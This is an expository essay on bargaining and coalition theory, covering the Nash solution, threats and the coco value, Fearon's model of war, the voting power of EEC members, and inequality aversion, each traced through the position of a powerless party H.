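Unlike the core and the Shapley value, which start from what each group of players can make, John Nash's bargaining theory starts from what two people would each have if they failed to agree. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two rational, equally skilled bargainers who could cooperate in more than one way, and asked how much each should expect to gain.

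He measured both people's gains from the disagreement point and set four conditions for a solution:

- No available agreement would make both people better off than the solution does.
- If the two people's situations are identical, they gain equally.
- Ruling out agreements that they would not have chosen anyway does not change the one they choose.
- Changing the units that measure one person's satisfaction makes no difference.

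Only one rule meets all four. If A and H would have dA and dH after talks fail, they choose the shares xA and xH that give the largest value of

(xA − dA) × (xH − dH).

To prove this, Nash chose units in which the agreement with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No available agreement can then offer gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that agreement, and otherwise a gain of 1 each, would have a product above 1. Nash then added imaginary agreements until the set was symmetric, keeping each pair's total at 2 or less. In this larger set, the first two conditions select a gain of 1 each. By the third condition, removing the imaginary agreements doesn't change this result.

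If both people value money in proportion to its amount, the product is largest when their gains are equal. Each gets their disagreement payoff plus half of what the two gain by agreeing. Suppose A and H can divide 100 if they agree, and H gets nothing if they don't:

| A's payoff if talks fail | Gain from agreeing | A gets | H gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

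Nash considered only situations in which both people could gain, so the last row is, strictly speaking, outside his theory. It shows the limit of the formula's results as A's own payoff approaches 100.

H does worse if it is poor and values each extra unit of money less than the last. Suppose four times as much money is worth only twice as much to H, while A values money in proportion to its amount. The product is then largest when H gets 33.3, even if A would get nothing without a deal. Nash's solution gives H less because H would rather have a modest sum for certain than take a chance on a larger one.

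### Where H's 50 comes from

In every row of the table, H gets nothing if talks fail. Its share of the deal falls from one row to the next because A loses less and less when H refuses.

Suppose a charity will pay A and H a total of 100 if both sign a form. H may be frail and unable to produce anything, but A gets nothing without H's signature. H therefore has a veto and adds 100 to what A can get alone, so H is not a null player. If the charity would pay A 90 without H's signature, H's refusal would cost A only 10, and H could expect half of that, or 5. For two people dividing money, the Nash bargaining solution gives the same split as the Shapley value.

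H's 50 also depends on the charity. If the charity gave in and paid A the full amount after H refused, or let someone else sign in H's place, H would lose the 50.

Nash gave both bargainers this kind of protection by assuming that neither could affect the other's well-being without consent. One of his examples shows how much the assumption matters. Jack has a pen, a toy and a knife, which together are worth 20 to Bill and only 4 to Jack. Bill has a book worth 2 to himself and 4 to Jack. If they can pay each other money, their best trade is to swap all four items, for a total gain of 18. Bill also pays Jack 9, so each is 9 better off.

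Now suppose Bill can take everything Jack brought, including a hat worth 2 to each of them, but not Jack's money. Bill is 22 better off and Jack is 6 worse off before they begin to talk. The only worthwhile trade left is for the book, which creates a gain of 2. Jack ends up 5 worse off than he started, although his belongings and Bill's tastes are the same as before.

### Leaving for a better offer

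Nash's RAND Corporation paper *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) described two ways of reaching a solution, one using axioms and the other using a model of the negotiation itself. In the best-known model of negotiation, by the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1982), two parties take turns proposing how to divide 100, and money is worth less to them the longer they take to agree.

Suppose two parties take turns proposing how to divide 100, and money that arrives one round later is worth 90% as much. Let x be the amount a proposer can expect. A party that refuses an offer becomes the next proposer and can expect x a round later, which is worth 0.9x now, so it accepts no less than 0.9x. The proposer keeps 100 − 0.9x, which must equal x, so x is about 52.6. If money a round later is worth 99% as much, x is about 50.3. As the loss from delay shrinks, the division approaches 50 each, which is Nash's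 solution when neither party gets anything without a deal.

H's urgency weakens its position here. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1% for A and 5% for H, and A makes the first proposal, A gets about 84 and H about 16.

Now suppose A could abandon the talks with H and get 30 elsewhere. A can get the 30 only by leaving, and it won't leave talks that will bring it about 50, so H still gets about 50. Economists often treated such an outside option as A's disagreement payoff, which would give A 65 and H 35. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) called this naive in *An outside option experiment*.

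If A could get 90 elsewhere, it would leave unless H offered at least 90. H does not have to offer more, so H keeps the remaining 10, which is everything it adds. Binmore and colleagues tested their way of predicting a deal against the conventional one in an experiment, and theirs performed well.

| What A could get elsewhere | H's share if A's alternative counts as a disagreement payoff | H's share if A has to leave to get it |
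|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 35 | 50 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 90 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Either column can be right, depending on the situation. If a factory can make 90 with temporary staff during a strike, it earns that money while talks continue, so its workers can expect 5 of the 100 it makes when they return. If the strike shuts the factory and the owner's only alternative is to sell the site for 90, the workers can expect 10.

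Ray and Vohra (2024) apply a similar distinction to groups. Their solution, like Nash's, maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. What a group could get by leaving only sets a minimum on what its members will accept in total. Suppose A and B could make 90 without H and 100 with it. If all three had to agree or else fall back on 40 for A, 20 for B and 0 for H, they would split the gain of 40 equally and H would get 13.3, as it does under equal surplus division. But that would leave A and B with 86.7 between them, less than the 90 they could make alone, so H gets only 10. In the running example A and B can make 100 without H, so the same minimum leaves H with nothing.

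### Paying to be left alone

So far, the worst that A could do was leave H with nothing. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the theory to parties that can threaten each other. Each party first chooses what it will do if talks fail, and they then bargain with those threats in place. Game theorists call these variable threats, as opposed to fixed threats, where the situation itself determines what happens without a deal.

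When the parties divide money, A's share is half of the total plus half of the difference between A's disagreement payoff and B's (A's minus B's). A therefore gains from anything that raises this difference, even if it lowers A's own disagreement payoff.

Suppose A can make 100 without H, and can harm H by 30 at a cost of 10 to itself. If talks fail, A has 90 and H has −30, a total of 60. An agreement keeps the total at 100, and they split the gain of 40 equally, so A ends up with 110 and H with −10. H pays A 10 to be left alone, and A avoids the 10 that harming H would cost.

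A gains from a threat like this whenever carrying it out would hurt H more than it would hurt A. If it lowered A's payoff by 30 as well, the difference between their payoffs would stay the same and A would gain nothing from the threat. H could also protect itself if it could do equal damage in return. With both threats in place, A would have 60 and H −40 if talks failed. The difference would be 100 again, so H would pay nothing.

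This works only if H owns something worth 10 that A wants and cannot simply take, such as savings in an account that only H can open. If A could take the savings, they would already be part of A's 100. If H has nothing to hand over, the best agreement A can get leaves it with 100 and H with 0, the same as without the threat. H is therefore safe from extortion in the limiting case, though A could still threaten H to get money from someone who cares about H. Hume's creatures would not be safe, because a master could use threats to make them work.

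H may also doubt A's threat, because if H refuses to pay, A has to spend 10 to hurt H and gets nothing for it. Nash's solution therefore needs some way for A to commit to carrying out the threat. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, offer a firmer foundation for his theory, then apply similar reasoning to two parties who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's single encounter. For example, someone who runs a protection racket has a reason to break a window even when it costs more than the missing payment, because other payments are due next month.

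### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show that the main solutions with variable threats all give the same answer for two parties who can pay each other money. They call this answer the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, and give a formula for it.

The coco value formula divides a situation into two imaginary games. In the cooperative game, the players share their total payoff equally, so both want the largest total. In the competitive game, each player gets half its lead over the other, so each wants the largest lead. A player's coco value is its half of the largest possible total, plus what it gets when both play the competitive game as well as they can.

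In the example with the threat, A and H get 50 each from the cooperative game. In the competitive game, A is 100 ahead if it leaves H alone and 120 ahead if it harms H, so it harms H and gets 60, while H gets −60. Adding the two games' payoffs gives 110 for A and −10 for H, as before.

Kalai and Kalai illustrate the coco value with two hot-dog sellers who each choose between an airport, where they can sell 40 hot dogs, and a beach, where they can sell 100. If they go to the same place, they split the sales. One seller makes $1 on each hot dog and the other makes $2. Together they earn the most, $240, if the $1 seller goes to the airport and the $2 seller goes to the beach. If they compete, both go to the beach, where the $1 seller makes $50 and the $2 seller makes $100. The coco value gives them $95 and $145, so the $2 seller pays the other $55 to go to the airport.

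The $1 seller can ask for that much because it can take half of the beach's customers. Without a cart, it could take none of them, and the $2 seller would be alone at the beach and keep the full $200.

In another example, only one player can act, by giving up $1 so that the other gains $3. Under the coco value, the passive player pays $2, which leaves each player $1 better off. If A had a medicine that cost it $1 and was worth $3 to H, H could get it for $2 without being able to threaten A. But H would need to have the $2, because a selfish A would not give the medicine away.

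One of Kalai and Kalai's axioms, that an extra option never leaves a player worse off, explains why the threat against H succeeds. Suppose A could only harm H, and H could either suffer the harm or pay 10 to stop it. A would have 90 and H −30 if H suffered the harm, and A would have 110 and H −10 if H paid, so A would be 120 ahead either way. Other axioms then require A's value to be at least 120 above H's. Since the most they can have between them is 100, A gets at least 110. If A can also leave H alone, it has an extra option, so its value cannot fall. Removing H's separate option to pay cannot raise H's value, so A still gets at least 110.

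Much of Kalai and Kalai's discussion is about an arbitrator who wants an efficient and fair outcome that both sides would accept voluntarily. They do not claim to describe how people actually bargain. The arbitrator would tell H to pay A 10 in return for A doing nothing to H. H might accept, since −10 is better than −30, but few people would call the result fair.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) study a value that divides the gains from cooperation among two or more players according to their threat powers. They prefer Harsanyi's definition of it to Shapley's original one. Harsanyi's method calculates how much more each group could get than everyone else if the two sides fought, then averages the results over the groups a player could belong to. Suppose that A, in the running example, can harm H by 30 by giving up 10 itself. A then gets 70, B gets 40 and H gets −10. Without the threat the shares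 were 60, 40 and 0, so the threat moves 10 from H to A.

### Rules that do not reward threats

In *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, a post on a forum for AI safety research, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor (2022) objected that automatically adopting a rule like the coco value would encourage players to invent ever more harmful threats. In the running example, if A found a way to harm H by 130 instead of 30, still at a cost of 10, H's payment would rise from 10 to 60.

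A rule could instead ignore any harm that A would not do for its own sake. Where only A can act, the rule could give A what it would get by doing whatever suited it best, and give H the rest. A would get 100 and H would pay nothing, however severe the threat. H would also get the medicine for 1, which just covers A's cost, and be 2 better off instead of 1.

The rule has drawbacks. A baker with a loaf he would otherwise throw away would have to sell it for almost nothing, since he loses nothing by giving it up. To get more, he would have to agree on a price before baking it. The rule also doesn't protect H from theft. If A wants H's garden and can easily take it, A would do so out of self-interest, so H would either lose the garden or pay its full value to keep it.

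A would also have to accept the rule, and it has no reason to give up a threat that works. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the threatened party give in only some of the time, which it can do without A's agreement. Suppose you have to divide $10 with someone who always demands $9. If you accept slightly less than five times in nine, they get slightly less than $5 on average, so they would have done better to ask for half.

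H can work out a similar policy. Suppose A demands 10 and H pays half the time. A gets 110 when H pays and 90 when H refuses, because A then has to carry out its threat. This averages 100, which A could have had without making a threat. If H pays slightly less than half the time, A loses on average by making the threat.

The policy works only if A knows about it and responds to it. If A makes the threat anyway, H loses about 20 on average, twice what it would lose by always paying. H must also refuse more often when A loses less by harming it. If A loses only 1, H can pay at most one time in eleven without making the threat profitable.

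A commenter on the essay doubted that such policies would prevent threats. The target wants to commit to a policy that makes threats unprofitable, but the threatener has the same reason to commit to making threats no matter what the target does. If both commit, A loses 10 and H loses 30 with each refusal.

### What it costs to take

A may lose a lot by taking something from H, even if H cannot win a fight. Political scientists have studied this in models of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when both could avoid the losses of war by agreeing in advance to the result.

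He gives the example of two players who can divide $100 by agreement or fight over it at a cost of $20 each. Each has an even chance of winning the whole amount, so fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each of them. Any division that gives both of them more than $30 is better for both than a fight. More generally, if A wins with probability p and war costs the two sides cA and cH, as fractions of the prize, both prefer any settlement in which A's share is between

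p − cA and p + cH.

H is sure to lose in the limiting case, so p is 1. If it costs A 20 to take a prize of 100, fighting leaves A with 80, so H can keep up to 20 without giving A a reason to fight. If H had a 5% chance of winning, it could keep up to 25.

H can keep at most 20, and it may get much less. H would only lose by fighting, so it would accept any offer. If A can make one final offer, it will offer H nothing. If they split the gain from avoiding a fight equally, as in Nash's solution, H gets half the difference between A's cost of fighting and its own. H gets 5 if fighting would cost A 20 and H 10, and nothing if it would cost them 20 each. If it would cost A 10 and H 30, H gets −10, meaning it pays A 10, as in the extortion example.

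H is in a better position if it already holds something that isn't worth taking, like the garden that was worth 5 and took effort worth 8 to seize. A can demand part of the garden's value, but H can ignore the demand unless A can commit itself to fighting at a loss. If H has a house that is worth 100 to A and takes effort worth 20 to seize, H has to give up at least 80 to keep A from seizing it. The 20 that H keeps is safe only while seizing it would take A at least that much effort, whatever A promised before it became stronger.

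A and H also have to be able to divide the house's value, since H cannot keep a fifth of a house. Fearon thinks parties can usually do this by paying each other, or by drawing lots as Mafia families apparently did for construction contracts. Here, A could pay H 20 to move out, or they could hold a lottery that gives H a one-in-five chance of keeping the house.

The table shows how H's position changes as taking becomes cheaper. The prize is always 100, and fighting always costs H 10:

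| Cost to A of taking the prize | Most H can keep | H's share if they split the gain from not fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −4.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −5 |

A negative share means H gives up the whole prize and also pays to avoid being hurt. If H has nothing else to pay with, it gets zero. If A can take the prize without losing anything, even the settlement most favourable to H leaves it with nothing.

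H's fraction of the prize can shrink even if the taker's loss from taking it never falls. If the prize grows from 100 to 1,000 and the taker would lose 20 either way, H can still keep 20, but that is now 2% of the prize instead of 20%. Mohseni's condition concerns the same ratio, because it requires humans to be able to impose losses that are large relative to what AI can produce.

H's share also depends on what A believes. If A thinks taking the prize would cost 5 when it would really cost 20, A will not willingly leave H more than 5. H can tell A about the mistake, but A has little reason to listen, because H would say the same thing if the cost were 5. Fearon sees this kind of incentive to mislead as one of the main reasons rational states go to war instead of settling.

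A may lose something by taking from H even if H does nothing. A few sheep on a remote island may be worth less than the boat trip to collect them, and an army that shells a town may destroy the workshops it wanted. A law that fines A 20 for robbing H protects H just as well, as long as someone collects the fine.

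## Minimum winning coalitions: who is worth including

In Nash's bargaining model, both parties have to agree before either gains anything. But a parliament, committee or alliance can often act when only some of its members agree, so whoever assembles a majority can choose who shares the gains and leave the others with nothing.

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker argued that when the winners' gains come from the losers, people will form coalitions just big enough to win. Suppose five legislators divide 100 by majority vote. Any three can take all of it and get 33.3 each. If they let in a fourth, they get only 25 each. Brams and Fishburn (1996), in *Minimal winning coalitions in weighted-majority voting games*, state Riker's size principle as a prediction that a winning coalition would stop winning if any one member defected. Riker expected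 organisers to recruit a few extra members when they could not be sure who would turn up.

If H has no vote, it cannot belong to a minimum winning coalition, because any group that wins with H also wins without it. H is also no use as a spare member in case another member defects.

The size principle does not specify how the winners split the prize. The sociologist William Gamson proposed in 1961 that each member expects a share in proportion to the resources it brings, such as votes or seats. Political scientists call this Gamson's law. Eric Browne and Mark Franklin found in 1973 that parties in European coalition governments divided cabinet posts almost exactly this way.

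Under Gamson's law, being small can be an advantage. Suppose three parties have 4, 3 and 2 seats, so that any two of them have a majority. The party with 3 seats would get three sevenths of the prize by joining the largest party, but three fifths by joining the smallest. The smallest party would get a third by joining the largest and two fifths by joining the party with 3. These two prefer each other, and the largest party gets nothing. Brams and Fishburn found that larger members tend to have more bargaining power if any minimum winning coalition can form, but that smaller members tend to do better if only the coalitions with the least total weight form. A party with no seats would take no share of the prize under Gamson's law, but including it brings nobody closer to a majority.

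### Buying votes one round at a time

*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models the negotiation itself. In the basic version of the game, a randomly chosen legislator proposes a division of 100, and the legislators vote on it without being able to amend it. If the proposal fails, a proposer is again chosen at random and the process repeats.

Suppose three voters are dividing 100 units, two votes pass a proposal, and delay does not reduce the total. Before a proposer is chosen at random, all three are in the same position, so each expects 33.3. If a proposal fails, each voter again expects 33.3 from the next round, so a voter will accept any offer of at least that much. The proposer needs one vote besides its own, so it offers 33.3 to one of the others, keeps 66.7 and gives the third voter nothing.

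These shares match what the voters expected at the start. Each voter has a one-in-three chance of proposing and keeping 66.7, a one-in-three chance of being the partner who receives 33.3, and a one-in-three chance of getting nothing, for an average of 33.3.

The proposer can buy a vote for less if money loses value with delay. If money received a round later is worth 90% as much, the partner accepts 30 and the proposer keeps 70. In a legislature of 101 members where money keeps its value despite delay, the proposer pays 50 others about 1 each and keeps about 50.5, and the other 50 members get nothing.

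Adding H, who can neither vote nor propose, changes nothing for the three voters, and H gets nothing in every round. The voter left out of the coalition also gets nothing, but could have expected 33.3 from the next round if the proposal had failed, whereas H could have expected nothing however long the talks went on.

A right to propose would help H even without a vote. Suppose H and the three voters are equally likely to be chosen to propose. When H proposes, it has to buy two votes at 30 each and keeps 40. H therefore expects 10, and each voter expects 30. Each voter would expect 33.3 if H never proposed. As in the variants of Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, H gains from a rule that the others would rather drop.

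Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) report in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* that proposers in earlier majority-rule experiments mostly paid just enough others to win and left the rest out. The first proposal usually passed, and the winners divided the money more equally than the theory predicts. Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, found that Baron and Ferejohn's model was better than Gamson's law at predicting how outcomes change with the rules, but that proposers got much less than the model predicted. Their partners refused small shares and held out for a more conventional split, which they could do because the proposer needed their votes.

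Members of real councils often have different numbers of votes. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) studied a game much like Baron and Ferejohn's, but with unequal votes. They found that members with few votes can usually replace a member with many, so a member's power is exactly proportional to its votes. A country with 1 vote out of 17 would then expect about 6% of what the council divided. Luxembourg once had 1 vote out of 17, but it could not replace any other member in a winning coalition.

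### A member whose vote never counted

The European Economic Community, the predecessor of the European Union, began in 1958 with six member states. Their governments voted in its Council of Ministers, where France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A qualified majority was 12 of the 17 votes.

Luxembourg could change the result only if the other states in favour had exactly 11 votes between them. This was impossible because, as *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) points out, all the others had an even number of votes. *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) lists the four minimum winning coalitions. One is France, Germany and Italy, and the other three are any two of those states with both Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg is in none of them. If the treaty had given France, Germany and Italy 2 votes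 each, Belgium and the Netherlands 1 each and Luxembourg 0, and had required 6 votes, every decision would have been the same.

Game theorists call a member like this a dummy. According to *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025), Steven Brams and Paul Affuso were probably the first academics to show, in 1976, that Luxembourg had been one.

The Banzhaf power index measures how much a member's votes matter by counting the winning coalitions that would lose without that member. Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power* lists all 14 winning coalitions in the 1958 Council. France, Germany and Italy are each necessary in 10 of them, Belgium and the Netherlands in 6 each, and Luxembourg in none. These counts add up to 42, so France's index is 10/42, or 23.8%.

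The Shapley–Shubik index is the Shapley value of a game in which a winning group gets 1 and a losing group gets nothing. It equals the fraction of all orders of arrival in which a given member turns a losing group into a winning one. *Brexit* (2018), which studies how a country's departure changes the power of those that remain, follows Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover in preferring this index for questions about who gets what share of a prize. The Banzhaf index is better suited to questions about who influences a decision. The nucleolus, which the core led to earlier, can also serve as a measure of power:

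| Member state | Votes | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.8% | 23.3% | 25% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 14.3% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Luxembourg was still much better protected than H. Under the Treaty of Rome, which founded the Community, the plain 12-vote rule applied when the Council acted on a proposal from the Commission, the body that drafted the Community's laws. The Council could amend a proposal only unanimously, so France, Germany and Italy could pass a draft that Luxembourg disliked but could not rewrite it at Luxembourg's expense without its consent. One of the Commission's nine members came from Luxembourg, and the treaty forbade all nine to take instructions from any government.

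When the Council acted without a Commission proposal, the 12 votes had to come from at least four states, so the three largest states needed a fourth. Luxembourg could cast the deciding vote if Belgium and the Netherlands were both against. Its Shapley–Shubik index was one in 60, or 1.7%.

Some decisions required unanimity, including the admission of new members and the harmonisation of certain taxes. In 1965, France boycotted the Council, partly because the treaty was about to move more decisions to majority voting. The dispute ended in January 1966 with the Luxembourg Compromise, which recorded France's view that talks should continue until everyone agreed when a state's very important interests were at stake. For years afterwards, governments seldom outvoted one another, so a state's objection could affect a decision even when its vote could not change the result.

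The treaty could take effect only after all six states had ratified it, so Luxembourg had agreed to the voting rule that made it a dummy. Luxembourg also had a large steel industry, so it was far from a null player in the Community's economy. H has no vote that counts, no treaty to ratify, and no comparable economic resource.

Luxembourg gained voting power when Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the Community in 1973. The four largest states now had 10 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 5, Denmark and Ireland 3, and Luxembourg 2, and a decision needed 41 of the 58 votes. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but its Shapley–Shubik index rose from zero to about 1%. The four largest states together had 40 votes, one too few, and so did any three of them with Belgium and the Netherlands. In either case, Luxembourg could supply the missing vote.

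Brams and Affuso noticed that adding members to a voting body can raise the power of an existing member whose share of the votes falls. This happened to Luxembourg again in 1981, when Greece joined. *Voting in the European Union* reports that Luxembourg then had as much voting power as Denmark and Ireland, although they each had one more vote. Luxembourg's Shapley–Shubik index was about 3%.

Luxembourg was a dummy only because of how its 1 vote combined with the others' votes, so a change in the votes or the threshold could end that. A member with no votes stays a dummy however many states join and wherever they set the threshold.

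### When a poor fallback is an advantage

A party may be weak because its votes don't count or because it has nothing to fall back on if talks fail. Under majority rule, the second kind of weakness can help the party.

Miller and colleagues changed Baron and Ferejohn's game so that after a failed proposal, talks end for good one time in three, and each player then gets a fixed fallback. In one version, the fallbacks are 0, 20 and 40 and the players can divide 100 if they agree. These are the numbers of the running example, except that H now has a vote. If all three must agree, they can expect the same shares as under equal surplus division, so A gets the most and H the least. Under majority rule, the order reverses:

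| Player | Fallback | Expected payoff if all must agree | Expected payoff if two votes are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 53 | 24 |
| B | 20 | 33 | 34 |
| H | 0 | 13 | 43 |

A voter accepts any offer at least as good as what it can expect after voting no. If talks might end, which would leave A with 40 and H with nothing, H will accept a smaller offer than A. A and B therefore both choose H when they propose, so H is in every winning coalition and A gets something only when it makes the proposal.

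A proposer must offer H about 28 for its vote, and A or B about 29. The difference is small because A is so often left out that it cannot expect much from another round. But a proposer who needs only one more vote will choose the player who accepts the least. If the fallbacks are 0, 0 and 60, the gap is wider, because the first two players each need an offer of 25 and the third needs 37. The third player then expects 25 under majority rule and 73 if everyone must agree.

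Miller and colleagues also prove that under any rule short of unanimity, the player with the best fallback never has the highest expected payoff if players agree at once. A majority may even pass an agreement that leaves everyone, including those who voted for it, worse off than if talks had ended. A voter might accept such an agreement because, if talks went to another round, the next proposer could leave that voter out.

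In an experiment to test the theory, 240 students in Bilbao divided 100 tokens in groups of three, for 30 games each. Half the sessions used majority rule and half required unanimity. As predicted, the player with the best fallback earned the most under unanimity, and the other players included that player significantly less often under majority rule. Even so, that player's average payoff under majority rule was significantly lower than the others' only when the fallbacks were 0, 0 and 60.

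When all three students had a fallback of 20 and two votes were enough, 65% of proposals paid only one player besides the proposer, rising to 85% in the last ten games. The most common proposal was 60 for the proposer, 40 for one partner and nothing for the third player. When everyone had to agree, nearly every proposal gave something to all three. Players with a fallback of zero then received offers of about 20 on average, roughly twice what the theory predicted. Unanimity also made agreement harder. With fallbacks of 0, 20 and 40, only 30% of first proposals passed, compared with 78% under majority rule.

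H's advantage here comes from having a vote. If H loses its vote and two votes are still needed, A and B have to agree with each other. A can then expect 60 and B 40, as under the Shapley value, and H's expected payoff falls from 43 to 0. The advantage also depends on A being unable to leave the talks, since A can collect its 40 only if they end by chance. If A could take its 40 whenever it disliked the result of a vote, H and B could not force A to accept nothing.

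### Coalitions that eliminate their members

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a setting in which any group with more than half of the total strength can eliminate everyone else. Unlike a legislator who loses a vote, an eliminated player cannot win the next one. The survivors divide the available resources in proportion to their strength, and nobody can make a binding promise not to eliminate an ally later.

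Suppose three parties have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them are stronger than the third, so none looks safe. But if 4 and 5 eliminated 3, then 5 would be stronger than 4 and would eliminate it too. Party 4 can foresee this, so it refuses to join 5. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so no pair forms and all three survive. Party 4 protects party 3 because it needs 3's strength to hold back 5, whether or not it cares about 3.

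If a fourth party, H, is added with a strength of zero, the other three can eliminate H and face each other exactly as they did before, so eliminating H puts none of them in danger. They could then divide anything H held.

A strength of less than 1 does not help H either. The other three still eliminate it and keep one another. If H joined 3 and 4 against 5, party 4 would have more than half of the new group's strength and would eliminate both H and 3.

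With a strength of 2, H is safe but party 5 can be eliminated, because H, 3 and 4 together have 9 of the total strength of 14. None of the three has more than half of the 9. If two of them eliminated the third, the stronger of the two could then eliminate the weaker, so the weaker has a reason to refuse. Parties 3 and 4 also get larger shares of the prize by keeping H instead of 5. Party 3, for example, gets three ninths instead of three twelfths.

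International relations theorists found a similar dividing line between states. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, asked whether states could stay independent with nobody above them to enforce agreements. In their model, resources are also military strength, and every state wants more of them. They concluded that anarchy is stable in at least one such world, though an abstract one.

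Their theory calls a state essential if it belongs to at least one minimum winning coalition, and inessential otherwise. An essential state under threat can offer one of its attackers a place in a different winning coalition, but an inessential state cannot, because no coalition needs it to win.

Whether a state is essential depends on the other states' resources as well as its own. Suppose four states have 45, 30, 20 and 5 percent of the world's resources, and a coalition needs more than 50 percent to win. The state with 5 percent is essential because the states with 30 and 20 have exactly 50 together and need it to win. If the shares were 40, 30, 25 and 5 instead, any two of the three larger states could win without the smallest, so it would be inessential.

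The larger states also have less reason to fear a rival that takes over an inessential state, because this can never give the rival a majority it did not already have. If two states together have more than half of all resources and neither does alone, they form a minimum winning coalition, so both are essential. For example, if the state with 40 took the smallest state's 5, it would have 45, still short of a majority.

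The states with 30 and 25 could still stop the largest from taking the 5, since together they are stronger. If states always united against any attack, even inessential states would lose nothing. But those two states would need a reason to resist, such as fear that an unpunished attacker would come for them next. They would also have to turn down a share of the 5.

H is inessential whatever the other states have, because it adds nothing to a coalition's total. A coalition with exactly 50 needs only a little more to win. The state with 5 can supply it, but adding H leaves the total at 50.

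## Concern for the weak party and limits to what the strong want

In the models so far, A and B care only about their own shares and always want more. Bargaining theory doesn't require either assumption. Nash and Shapley took the players' wants as given, and a player may well want H to have enough to eat. Economists call wants like this, which give weight to what other parties receive, other-regarding preferences.

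### A taste for giving

In the simplest case, one party likes to give away a fixed share of its income. If A and B divide the 100 by the Shapley value, A gets 60 and B gets 40. If B likes to give away a tenth of its income and A gives nothing, H gets 4 and B keeps 36. A and B could still leave H out and keep the whole 100, but B prefers keeping 36 and feeding H to keeping all 40.

The gift depends on B's wealth and B's concern for H. B can get anything from 20 to 60 in the core, so H could get from 2 to 6, depending on a negotiation it has no part in. H would get twice as much if B gave away a fifth of its income instead of a tenth, and nothing if a selfish heir took B's place.

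B now spends money on H much as it might on a garden or a holiday. H can't bargain over the amount because B can feed H without H's agreement, just as people feed stray cats without negotiating with them. H would have some bargaining power if B wanted something H could refuse, such as H's company.

H might also threaten to hurt itself, as a hunger striker does. In Nash's theory of threats, a threat helps the party who makes it only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more. If a hunger strike hurt H as much as losing 10 and distressed B as much as losing 3, H would gain nothing by threatening one. Real hunger strikers can sometimes embarrass a government in front of its voters, but that power to do harm is separate from any distress the government feels on their behalf.

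### Caring about the gap

Some people give because they dislike being much better off than others. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, put this into a formula. A person's satisfaction is

own income − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind).

Each average covers all the other players, counting zero for anyone who isn't ahead in one average and anyone who isn't behind in the other. The weight α measures how much the person minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α, because people usually mind being behind more. They also assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1, since someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar to be a dollar less ahead.

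If A has 100 and faces only H, who has nothing, giving H 1 costs A 1 and narrows the gap between them by 2. The narrower gap is worth 2β to A, so A gives only if β is more than 1/2. Every further unit has the same effect until the two are level. With a β of 0.6, A gives H 50, and with a β of 0.4 it gives nothing.

Now suppose B is also present and has less than A. If A gives H 1, its lead over H shrinks by 2 and its lead over B shrinks by 1, a total of 3. The formula averages over the two other players, so this is worth 3β/2 to A. A gives only if 3β/2 is more than 1, which means β must be more than 2/3.

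With n players the threshold is (n − 1)/n, or 0.9 for ten players and 0.99 for a hundred. Each unit A gives to H lowers A's average lead over the other players by 2 if H is the only other player, but by about 1.01 if there are a hundred players. The formula therefore allows little concern for one badly off person in a large group.

In the running example, where A has 60 and B has 40, an A with a β above 2/3 gives H 20. It stops when it has 40 left, because giving more would put it behind B. B gives nothing, however much it dislikes being ahead. Each unit it gave would narrow its lead over H, but B values that less than the unit itself, and giving would also put it further behind A. With a fixed taste for giving, B would have given 4, so which party gives can depend on the kind of concern.

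To fit the offers people make in bargaining experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have a β of 0, 30% have 0.25 and 40% have 0.6. Under these assumptions, the 40% would give H half if they were alone with it, but nobody would give H anything if a third player were present. The value of 0.6 is a rough guess, because an offer of half shows only that a person's β is above 1/2. Some of these people may be above 2/3.

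Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that their formula is too extreme when one person decides how much to give another, because many people give something between nothing and half. They suggest that discomfort at being ahead may increase faster as the lead grows. For example, if A's discomfort equals the square of its lead, divided by 200, A keeps 75 of the 100 and gives H 25.

Competition can make people who dislike inequality act as if they were selfish. Alvin Roth and colleagues ran an experiment in four countries in which nine people each offered a share of a sum of money to a tenth, who could accept only the highest offer. Within about six rounds, the tenth person was getting everything. Fehr and Schmidt prove that their formula leads to this result whatever weight the players give to inequality. A bidder who holds back can't prevent inequality, because someone else will win and leave that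 bidder with nothing.

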